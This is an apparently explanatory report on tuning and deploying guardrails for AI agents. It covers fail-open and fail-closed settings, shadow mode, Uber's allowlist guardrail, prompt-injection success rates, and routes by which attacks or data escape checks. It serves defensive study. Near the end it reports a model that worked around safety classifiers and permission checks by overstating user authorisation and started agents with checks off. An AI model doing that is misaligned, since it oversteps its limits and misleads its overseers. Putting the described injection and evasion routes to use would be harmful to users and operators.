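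People usually notice quickly when a central policy is too strict, because agents stop working. A policy that is too lenient can go unnoticed for months, since agents keep working even when a region is missing or an application's tags hide most of a prompt from the guardrail. Bedrock runs local guardrails as well as the central one, so they can partly compensate for a central policy that is too lenient, but not for one that is too strict.

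For this reason AWS advises administrators to attach a new policy to a few accounts first and, after each change, to look at the effective policy of representative accounts further down the tree. That check would show a replaced guardrail or a missing region, but finding out whether the filter strength was a bad choice takes test messages with known answers. AWS Greenlight, the preview service that drafts rules from company procedures, also looks for combinations of access that could let an agent take an unintended action (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). For example, one team might request permission to read customer records and another might request permission to email outside addresses. Each permission can look harmless to the team that requested it, and only someone who can see both will notice that together they let an agent send the records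 out of the company.

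## How are guardrails tuned and put into service?

Operators usually start by running a guardrail on live traffic with blocking turned off. They adjust it until its errors look acceptable and then turn on blocking, often for a small share of traffic first. They also have to decide what the guardrail inspects, what confidence level triggers a block, how long each check may take, and what happens if the guardrail fails.

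### What to inspect

An agent may take dozens of steps to handle one request, and the risks differ from step to step. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a service that lets developers choose different checks for each step. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the service returns scores between 0 and 1 and never blocks anything itself, so developers must write the code that acts on the scores.

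At a gateway, the operator writes rules that select which traffic to check. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* recommends sending only relevant traffic to a content filter, and its sample rule selects JSON and text but skips internal messages between components. A rule that is too narrow leaves calls unchecked. Google Cloud's troubleshooting advice for semantic governance policies lists a request path that the rule doesn't match as one reason a call may get no verdict.

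The operator also decides how much data the guardrail receives. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security provider, along with the recent conversation, earlier tool results and the agent's reason for choosing the tool. This gives the provider more context for its decision, but Microsoft warns that the provider may store the data in another region.

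Each check takes time. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model took 0.6 seconds per tool call on a benchmark where agents made an average of 4.22 calls per task. That added 2.5 seconds to each task, or about 7% of the total time. Few people would notice the delay in a task that takes half a minute, but a customer waiting for a one-line answer might.

### Choosing a threshold

A vendor's published error rates are a poor basis for choosing a threshold, because the same filter can perform very differently on different kinds of violation. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations in one set and 46% in another, which consisted of prompt injections against agents. Its false-block rates were nearly the same, at 9% and 10%.

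Operators therefore need scores from their own traffic. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends this procedure:

1. Run the filter without enforcement at a plausible threshold, such as 0.7.
2. Collect scores for days or weeks.
3. Calculate the error rates at each threshold from messages with known labels. If there are none, label samples of messages with high, low and middling scores.
4. Set the chosen threshold and turn on enforcement.

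Sampling by score can mislead. Suppose 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 messages score below 0.2, and a reviewer reads 100 of them and finds no violations. The true violation rate among those 9,000 could still be as high as about 3%, or 270 missed violations. The reviewer also has to weight each score range by the number of messages in it, or the few high-scoring messages will distort the estimate. AWS's example ranges leave out scores from 0.7 to 0.8, just above the suggested starting threshold, where many false blocks are likely to be. Formal calibration can guarantee a limit on one error rate, but it also needs labelled examples that resemble live traffic.

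### When the guardrail doesn't answer

A guardrail can time out, crash or return something unreadable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a fail-closed policy as one that denies the action when this happens, and a fail-open policy as one that permits it. The default varies by product. MuleSoft's gateway, which can pass messages to Bedrock's filters, rejects a request if the filter fails.

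| Product | Time limit | If no verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio with an outside checker | 1 second | Runs the tool call, unless an administrator has chosen to block |
| Google's agent gateway (sample settings) | 1 second | Blocks the request |
| MuleSoft's gateway | 5 seconds, adjustable from 1 to 30 | Rejects the request, unless an administrator has chosen to allow |

A short time limit is risky when the guardrail fails open. A judge that takes 0.6 seconds on average will probably take more than a second on some calls, and under Copilot Studio's default those calls run unchecked. Calls with long inputs will probably go unchecked more often, since long inputs generally take longer to check.

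*Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, CrowdStrike's manual for an outside checker, explains that Copilot Studio lets the checker only allow or block a whole tool call. If an operator configures a rule to mask data instead, the checker reports the data but lets the call through unchanged.

A guardrail that is set to enforce a policy can still let calls through unchecked. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a policy engine with separate settings for whether to enforce a policy and what to do when a check returns no answer. By default, the engine lets those calls run even when it is enforcing, although its own documentation recommends blocking them. It writes a record of each unchecked call to disk before the call runs. Statistics need a separate category for these calls. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that counting them as compliant overstates the agent's reliability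 beyond what the evidence supports, while counting them as violations understates it.

Failing closed also has drawbacks. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system in which a language model checks every tool call. If that model becomes unavailable, every agent loses all its tools until the model recovers. Even when the model works, calls have to queue for it, and the 7-billion-parameter version handles only about 2.8 calls a second.

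Whether a guardrail should fail open or closed depends on the action. Failing closed makes sense for refunds, because the shop can ask customers to wait but may never recover a wrong refund. For a tool that only looks up opening hours, failing open is reasonable because a wrong call does little harm.

### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, a guardrail records its decisions without enforcing them. Google calls this a dry run, and Uber calls it shadow mode. Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* recommends starting this way, partly because the gateway blocks every request that lacks explicit permission once enforcement is on. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* advises operators to check the logs before turning on enforcement and compile a report of what the gateway would have blocked.

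AWS has two log-only switches for its policy engine, and they are easy to confuse. One applies to a single policy, so the shop can test a new rule while the existing rules stay in force. The other applies to the whole engine, so using it to test one new rule would also turn off the shop's refund limit during the test.

For each policy being tested, AWS counts the requests the policy matched and the requests whose outcome it would have changed. The second count is more useful because a new policy may match only requests that another policy already blocks. According to AWS, if the second count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic.

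That holds only while the other policies stay the same, because the engine compares each trial policy with the active policies but not with other trial policies. Suppose the shop permits refunds below $500 and tries out two new policies, one that permits refunds up to $1,000 and one that forbids refunds above $500 without a manager's approval. The engine already denies a $700 refund by default, so the forbid rule changes nothing and its count stays at zero. Once the shop activates the new permit, the same rule may block many refunds.

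A log-only trial also can't test how the agent reacts to a refusal. LeanGuard's agents often repeated a refused call, but in a trial the first call succeeds and the agent moves on. The logs record which calls the guardrail would have stopped, but not whether the agent would have found another way to finish the job.

A log with no alerts is hard to interpret. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a guardrail trial in a small production system that Wu runs. The guardrail monitors for internal errors that the agent has turned into plausible but false text. It raises alerts and lowers quality scores but doesn't block anything. Its first run in shadow mode exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days were clean. Wu had set the criteria for going live before looking at the trial data, to keep the results from influencing them.

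The monitor then raised no alerts in 12 days of live use. Wu reports its precision as undefined, since precision is the share of alerts that are correct and there were none. There may have been nothing to find, or the monitor could have missed something. In offline tests it caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds. A broken connection could also explain the lack of alerts. At one point during development, the connection that was supposed to put the monitor's findings into effect did nothing and gave no warning. An operator can rule out this kind of fault by sending a harmless test message that the guardrail should flag.

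### Uber's allowlist

Persona Guardrail, the system for Uber's customer-facing agents that Pal and colleagues described in October 2026, is a detailed example of these choices in production. It is based on an allowlist, a written description of the requests an agent is supposed to handle. A blocklist instead describes what to reject. If someone asks a ride-booking agent for medical advice, a list of known attacks won't stop the request, but an allowlist will, because it has nothing to do with booking rides.

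Uber builds the lists in four steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's code, tools, system prompt and product requirements, and drafts a list of the requests that the agent should handle.
2. The guardrail runs in shadow mode on live traffic. When customers make legitimate requests that the draft doesn't cover, the team adds them.
3. The team writes a blocklist of known attacks. It can include off-topic requests too, if the agent's owner wants to refuse them.
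4. The team looks for overlaps between the lists and resolves them, so that each kind of request falls under only one rule.

Teams need live traffic to build an allowlist because nobody can predict every legitimate request, and an incomplete list blocks real customers. But traffic doesn't show what the company wants the agent to do. If many customers ask a ride-booking agent for restaurant tips, someone still has to decide whether answering is part of its job. The agent's code doesn't show this either, because the agent may be able to do more than it should.

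At runtime, a language model checks the customer's message against that agent's lists and outputs a single token, allow or block. The same model later checks the agent's reply against separate lists, which rule out content such as confidential information and promises of services the agent can't provide. Each check must finish before the conversation can continue.

Uber also considered embedding similarity, a fine-tuned classifier, and embeddings combined with a language model. It chose the language model alone so that it could cover a new agent by writing new lists, without collecting examples or retraining.

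### Allowlist or blocklist?

To test the lists, the researchers built PAGE, a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four imaginary agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. About half the messages are benign. The rest are attacks, off-topic messages and 180 mixed messages that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one. Some off-topic messages, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent, are difficult because they would be fine for another agent.

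The researchers refined the allowlist by studying the first draft's errors and rewording the entries that caused them. The generic judge received only a general description of each agent. The main comparison excludes the mixed messages.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic judge | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
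| Allowlist, first draft | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Allowlist, refined | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

The refined allowlist missed 47 messages, compared with 249 for the generic judge. Of the 202 additional messages it caught, around 180 were off-topic and only about 22 were attacks. The allowlist therefore mainly keeps agents to their job, which is useful to a company that doesn't want its banking agent writing poems, but it improves security less than it improves the overall miss rate.

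The blocklist did badly on its own because it can't list everything that an agent isn't for. Pal and colleagues conclude that it doesn't usefully complement the allowlist, since adding it lowered accuracy by a point. But adding it also cut the miss rate by more than half. Whether that justifies the extra false blocks depends on how common violations are. In the benchmark, where half the messages are violations, adding the blocklist caught 27 more violations and wrongly blocked 46 more legitimate messages. If only 100 of 10,000 messages were violations, at the same rates it would catch about three more and wrongly block about 450 more legitimate messages.

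Uber's production system nonetheless keeps both kinds of list, including a central blocklist of attacks that all its agents share. The researchers don't explain why. Uber may consider an attack much worse than a false block, or its production blocklist may be more precise than the one in the test.

The researchers labelled the benchmark messages using the same allowlist that the guardrail enforces, so the benchmark measures how well the model applies the list. It can't show whether the list itself is right, for example whether it leaves out something customers legitimately want.

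They also refined the allowlist on the same messages they then used to score it. To check for overfitting, they split the benchmark in half, scored the first draft on one half, refined it, and scored the result on the other. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.0%, almost the same as in the main test, so the gain doesn't seem to come from memorising particular messages.

The refined allowlist blocked 92.2% of the mixed messages, which is correct if the policy is to refuse anything with a forbidden part. If the policy is to help with the legitimate part, those blocks are errors and the overall false-block rate rises to 17.1%. The false-block rate was 0.8% for the travel agent and 6.4% for the banking agent, even though both used the same model, so an average across agents can hide one that needs more work.

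### A 100-millisecond budget

Uber limits each check to a small, fixed share of the whole application's running time, and 90% of checks have to finish within 100 milliseconds. The commercial models the team tried over the internet couldn't meet this target consistently, so the team compared open models on its own servers.

| Model | Benign requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Generic attacks approved | Median time |
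|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The model Uber deployed let through more generic attacks than any of its rivals. Uber chose it because it blocked almost no legitimate requests and was faster than every model except the smallest, which blocked a third to a half of legitimate requests. The closest alternative, Qwen3-VL-30B, let through half as many attacks but was too slow. The comparison gives only one operating point for each model, so the deployed model may be more lenient rather than better at telling attacks from legitimate requests.

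The median check took 95 milliseconds, which left little room for 90% of checks to finish within 100. Uber sped up the checks by redesigning how it runs the model. About 93% of the text in each check consists of the same instructions and policy, so the servers can store the processed version and reuse it. The one-token answer also takes almost no time to generate. On a single processor handling 5 to 50 checks a second, the median was 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% of checks finished within about 61, excluding network delays. The researchers credit the new design with a reduction of about 30%, much less than the drop from 95 to 25 milliseconds, so the two sets of figures probably aren't directly comparable.

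To keep the timing predictable, Uber also limits each check to 4,096 tokens. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% were longer, and the system rejects these before they reach the model. Pal and colleagues don't explain what the customer then experiences. The system may block the message, even though many of these customers may have done nothing wrong, or let it through unchecked.

### Versions and rollback

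Uber changes the guardrail's behaviour mainly by editing the lists, and it never edits the lists in use. The team copies the current version, changes the copy and puts that through a series of tests:

1. The new version has to meet set standards on three groups of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks, and samples of live traffic. None of these examples can be ones that prompted the change.
2. A person who didn't make the change reviews it.
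3. It runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and the team examines the cases where it disagrees with the current version.
4. It starts blocking for a limited share of traffic.
5. If nothing goes wrong, it replaces the current version. Otherwise the team keeps or restores the old one.

Disagreements in step 3 show which messages to review, but not which version is right. If the new version allows 200 messages that the old one blocked, it may have fixed 200 false blocks or introduced 200 misses, and somebody has to read a sample to find out. A language model can propose edits based on past errors, but it can't change the labels or approve its own proposal.

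Because the lists are configuration, not code, the team can update one agent's policy without changing the software that serves the others. AWS's policy engine offers a simpler version of this, letting an operator switch a policy between log-only and active without deleting it. The change takes effect within seconds.

### Uber's production figures

Pal and colleagues report that in production the false-block rate is below 1% and the false-allow rate below 2% "across various agents". They don't give the number of agents, the period or the number of messages behind either figure.

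To label live messages, they have a stronger language model classify each one as permitted or not, using the agent's lists but without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then examine the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. This method is sensible, but if both make the same mistake, reviewers can catch it only when it falls in that sample.

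The low false-block rate is plausible, since the deployed model approved 99% to 100% of benign requests in the earlier comparison. But the rate probably doesn't include overlong messages. If the system blocks those and most are legitimate, it would stop closer to 3% of legitimate messages.

The false-allow rate is harder to reconcile with the tests, in which the same model let through 15% of generic attacks and the refined allowlist missed 4.7% of violations. Real attacks may be cruder than the test attacks, or the production lists may have improved. The production sample may also be too small, since even if the guardrail had missed nothing, the team would need about 150 real violations to be confident that the miss rate was below 2%. The researchers calculate the benchmark rate by dividing misses by violations, but they don't define the production rate. If they divided by all messages instead,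 and one message in a hundred were a violation, a guardrail that allowed everything would have a false-allow rate of only 1%.

Neither the benchmark nor the production figures cover tool calls. PAGE's four settings come from AgentDojo, but it doesn't run any tools or include AgentDojo's indirect injections. Persona Guardrail also checks each message separately, so it may miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking turns. Uber plans to add checks on whole conversations and on tool calls before they run.

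## How often do attacks get past guardrails?

In recent tests, attacks on AI agents succeeded from 0.1% to more than 50% of the time. Some models resist attacks better than others, but the tests also differ in how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacks are tailored to the system, and what counts as success. A bypass is a miss that an attacker causes deliberately, so the bypass rate depends on the attacker as well as the guardrail.

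Reported attack success rates for Anthropic's models vary widely. The latest Constitutional Classifiers, which stop a model from helping with weapons, had one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection succeeded 57.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when the model operated a graphical interface with safeguards on.

Part of this gap arises because the 57.1% is the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts, rather than the success rate per attempt. Reaching it requires an average success rate of at least 0.42% per attempt, which is still over 800 times the classifiers' rate. The tasks were also very different. The classifiers had to recognise a few dangerous subjects in a conversation, while the agent had to ignore an instruction planted in the middle of a job.

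### Gray Swan's injection benchmark

The most detailed recent figures for agents come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The security firm Gray Swan built it with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes its design and results.

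Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models. It removed duplicate entries and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a graphical interface. The attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

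With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% against the earlier Fable 5. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other developers' models, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest with graphical interfaces, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use.

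Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only five of 7,124 runs (0.07%). With so few successes, the true rate for these attacks could plausibly be from about 0.02% to 0.16%. Even the top of that range is well below the 0.4% success rate for single attempts against Opus 5.

These figures mostly measure the model's own resistance. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection, leaving on only the standard classifiers, which detect misuse such as cyberattacks. When one of these classifiers flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in 23% of runs, including about half of the coding runs. One attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 1,653 runs and four succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 5,471, too few to show which model is more resistant.

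The comparison between developers is less reliable. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Gray Swan also didn't test one model, Qwen 3.8, on graphical interfaces, so its overall score may make it look more secure than it is. The results are also slightly out of date, because Anthropic announced an upgrade to Fable 5.1 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

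### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The competitors wrote their attacks for other models. People tailor attacks to their targets, so a model that was targeted in a competition usually does worse on the resulting benchmark than one that wasn't. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports only models that weren't targets. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is therefore the success rate of someone who tries 15 attacks that worked on other models. A determined attacker can practise on the same model that a company uses and would probably succeed more often.

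A benchmark score can also change when the attacks do. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's test was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. The September results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rates more than doubled, to 4.8% and 6.5%. Gray Swan had also started testing with the fallback to an older model, but Anthropic found that this didn't make the models easier to attack, so the newer attacks and scenarios are the likelier cause.

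Attacks may still succeed in use even if none succeed in testing. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. But they aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try, so the uncertainty is larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, in a note on its alignment tests, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

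Some tests do let the attacker adapt. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card for Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. The 0.41% is probably the share of attempts that succeeded, because a share of scenarios that small would require at least 240 scenarios. An attacker with 200 attempts might therefore have a much higher than 0.41% chance of succeeding at least once.

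### How a low rate grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

By this calculation, an attack that works 0.41% of the time, the newer model's rate, has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. At the older model's 2.09%, the chance is over 98%. The newer model is five times as resistant to a single attempt, but the improvement is much smaller against an attacker who can keep trying.

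Attempts are rarely independent, though, so the formula needs checking against measurements. The table does this for Gray Swan's results.

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts, formula | 10 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

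The formula fits Fable 5.1 well but overestimates the risk for the other two, and by much more for Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attempt on its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. The formula predicts 86% after ten attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200.

This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that about a fifth of the scenarios were immune and each attempt on the rest had a 23% chance of success. A single attempt would then succeed about 18% of the time on average, and the success rate would level off just below 80% however long the attacker kept trying. When scenarios vary like this, the formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who repeats attempts of the same quality, but one who learns from each failure could exceed it.

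Real attackers may make far more than 200 attempts. The newsletter alphasignalai, in *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, reports about 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 by June 5, 2026, four days before the model's release. At that volume, a method that worked once in 10,000 attempts would succeed about ten times.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it. If 0.07% of the agents obeyed, the attacker could expect 0.7 successes per thousand emails. But many agents may use the same model, so their mistakes won't be independent. Most such emails would fool no agents, but a few might fool hundreds.

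For these reasons, a company should limit how often someone can try. Suppose an attack on the shop's refund agent has a 1% chance of working. Someone with 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Now suppose the guardrail notices half of the failed attempts and the shop closes the account the first time. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is

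0.01 / (0.01 + 0.495) = 2%

This works only if the attacker can't easily open another account. It works less well against indirect injection because the shop may not know who planted the text, and blocking the customer whose order contained it could punish the victim.

### What counts as a success

Gray Swan's benchmark tests for harmful actions, while many chatbot tests count harmful text. The results can differ because a model can refuse in words after making a forbidden tool call, as one sometimes did in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. A test of the refund agent should therefore record the refund call as well as the reply, since what matters is whether money left the account.

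Even with text alone, people disagree about what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek reported a dispute over examples that a researcher presented as harmful outputs from Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 hadn't written some of them and that the rest contained only general, already public information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. A company whose policy forbids the subject altogether would still count those general answers as bypasses, so the same transcript can raise one company's bypass rate but not another's.

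How often attacks succeed also depends on how they reach the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed an injection into the chat but did worse when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. Filtering only user input would therefore miss the attacks that the model handles worse.

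Anthropic also tested how the model behind Fable 5.1 responds when a user openly asks for something harmful. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware, ten times each without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The model refused 90.3% of them, and it refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. Its failure rates were therefore about 10% and 14%, roughly a hundred times its rate for a single hidden injection.

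That doesn't make injections a hundred times less dangerous, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to finish the task, whereas Gray Swan's attackers had to get a harmful action out of the agent. Open requests are probably also harder to judge. The same coding test included 61 legitimate requests, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and the model helped with 98.4% of them. A legitimate request like that can look almost identical to a malicious one, while an instruction to forward private messages is suspicious whenever it appears in someone else's email.

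OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from human red-teamers, people asked to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests, so the improvement doesn't simply come from refusing more often.

### What safeguards add

When Opus 4.6 worked in a graphical interface, the attacker's success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore prevented about a quarter of the breaches, a modest benefit against someone who can keep trying. In a constrained coding environment, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts even without safeguards, so the kind of work the agent did mattered more than whether the safeguards were on.

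Anthropic now uses two guardrails against injection in its coding agent. One inspects tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction, and the other blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past both. Anthropic argues that it has to defeat them independently, but the two may make related mistakes. For example, a planted instruction that resembles ordinary work could look harmless in the tool result and then lead to a tool call that also looks ordinary.

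A check on tool calls might reduce successful attacks, and its effect can be roughly estimated. Attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real dangerous actions, the coding agent's check on tool calls missed 17%. If the check also missed 17% of the actions that attackers caused, and its misses were unrelated to the model's failures, the attackers' chance of success would fall to about 0.17%. However, the 52 actions weren't attacks, and an attacker can choose actions that the check is likely to miss, so the real rate could be considerably closer to 1.0%.

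### Traffic and data that escape the check

All of these rates assume that the guardrail sees the attack. If it covers a share c of violations and misses a share m of those it covers, the overall miss rate is

1 − c(1 − m)

Suppose a gateway covers 95% of violations and misses 1% of those it covers. Then about 6% get through, most of them by routes the gateway doesn't cover. Halving the gateway's miss rate reduces the total only to 5.5%, while raising coverage to 99% reduces it to 2%. An attacker who knows about an uncovered route can use it every time, in which case the gateway's accuracy makes no difference.

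The most obvious gap is traffic that doesn't go through the gateway. For example, an agent may write a program that opens its own network connection. NVIDIA's OpenShell addresses this by applying its controls to the whole sandbox, including generated code and any processes the agent starts. Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* proposes also allowing each sandbox to connect only to a central gateway, so that every tool call, message to another agent and model request goes through it. The gateway would be Tigera's own, and the company describes the design as untested and based on published documentation.

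A guardrail can miss an attack if it doesn't inspect the messages that pass between agents. According to the security company Trend Micro, OpenShell controls what an agent can do on its host computer but doesn't inspect the messages agents exchange through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents with tools. Suppose a research agent reads a poisoned web page and passes a misleading summary to the refund agent. A network rule won't stop the message, because the connection between the two agents is permitted. The refund agent needs its own check on the resulting call.

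Checks can also miss secrets that the agent sends to its own model. *Egress Gates and the Prompt Data Boundary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this problem in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's sandbox can block files whose names suggest they contain secrets such as passwords. But if somebody has pasted a password into a comment in an ordinary file, the agent can read it and send it to OpenAI unchanged. Vaughan argues that conventional security scanners don't catch this because they can't inspect the requests that the agent assembles as it works. One remedy is a separate gate that masks secrets in each request just before it leaves the company's network.

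Personal data can also escape after the software masks the customer's first message. Figuera (2026), in *The Agent Needs Identity. The Model Does Not*, built a small support agent with invented customer records to see where this could happen. Such an agent might replace a customer's email address with a code before the model sees it. A lookup tool then restores the address to search the database, which returns the full record. Unless the software masks that record too, the next request to the model contains the address again. The data can also escape through streamed replies, logs and performance records.

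In Figuera's solution, the model sees only consistent codes, and trusted software restores the real values for each local operation. The agent can still tell that two messages concern the same customer. This protects privacy but wouldn't prevent a wrong refund, because the agent could issue one to a customer it knows only by a code.

Data can also change form before it reaches a check. A filter that looks for sixteen digits in a row will miss a card number that a spreadsheet has split across four columns, and it can't read a compressed file unless something unpacks it. Similarly, a network checkpoint can't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic that it can't decrypt. This can happen without an attacker, because ordinary software routinely splits, compresses and encrypts data. Google DeepMind's Tether reduces the problem by following labels on the data instead of trying to recognise the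 contents.

Finally, the agent itself may bypass the guardrail. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. At a million responses a day, that rate could still mean up to 100 incidents daily. A check that each agent loads for itself won't cover a new agent started without it, but a gateway can still check the new agent's calls if they all have to pass through it.

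## How often do guardrails block legitimate work?

In recent tests, the false-block rate ranged from 0% to 100%. It depends so heavily on the rule and the task that no single figure describes guardrails in general. Even a low rate can disrupt an agent's work, because a long task has many steps at which the guardrail could wrongly block it. The studies also count different things, and legitimate work can fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail.

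### Blocked, refused or failed

If the customer with the cracked kettle never gets the $60, the guardrail may have stopped a correct refund, which is a false block. The model may also have refused to propose the refund, or the agent may have looked up the wrong order and given up. These all look the same to the customer, but the shop has to find out which one happened because loosening a rule helps only if the guardrail was at fault.

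A guardrail can also be right to stop a call in a legitimate task. If the agent gets the refund amount wrong and proposes $600, the guardrail is right to block that call, even though the customer still deserves a refund.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) counts these cases separately. The researchers ran a research assistant and an IT support agent on 60 ordinary requests each and recorded the tool calls. Their guardrail learned from these recordings which tools may follow which, what their inputs may look like, and limits on length, running time and hour of the day. One rule lets an agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25.

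The researchers then tested each agent on 40 new legitimate requests and 10 violations.

| | Research assistant | IT support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 10% |
| Legitimate requests spoiled by the model's own error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Violations missed | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10% |

GPT-4.1, the underlying model, caused six of the interruptions by inventing file names or choosing irrelevant tools, and the guardrail correctly flagged those calls. An operator who counted every interrupted request against the guardrail would get 14 of 80, or 17.5%. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the model's errors rose from 6 to 37, so the same guardrail would have looked far worse by that count.

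It isn't always clear whether a block was a mistake. Half of the requests that Abaev and colleagues count as wrongly rejected had inputs up to five times longer than expected or took up to ten times as long to process. They suggest that the agent may have been malfunctioning in these cases. The other half followed legitimate sequences of steps that the 60 examples hadn't included. A guardrail that learns from past traffic will tend to block people whose requests are legitimate but unusual. With only 80 test requests, the actual rate of wrongful blocks could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%.

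### How small errors add up

The chance of a false block grows with the number of calls in a task. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls, and its errors are independent, it interrupts 39% of 50-call tasks at least once. Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate in the table for the two-stage check in its coding agent.

| False blocks per call | 10-call tasks interrupted | 50-call tasks | 200-call tasks |
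|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |

These figures change if the errors aren't independent. At a 1% false-block rate per call, a 50-call task averages 0.5 false blocks. If no task had more than one, the guardrail would interrupt 50% of tasks. If the false blocks were clustered so that every affected task had all 50 calls blocked, it would interrupt only 1%. Real guardrails probably cluster their errors somewhat, because a rule that wrongly blocks one kind of call will block it every time. That makes the fault easier to find and fix, but until someone fixes it, anyone whose work needs that kind of call can't finish it.

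An interrupted task may still succeed. Anthropic's coding agent can often find another way to finish, but LeanGuard's agents later completed fewer than one in ten refused actions properly, even with feedback. Published rates may refer to calls, messages or whole tasks. Uber's production rate of under 1% comes from checks on single messages, so it can't be compared directly with a share of interrupted tasks.

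### Rules that react to the type of action

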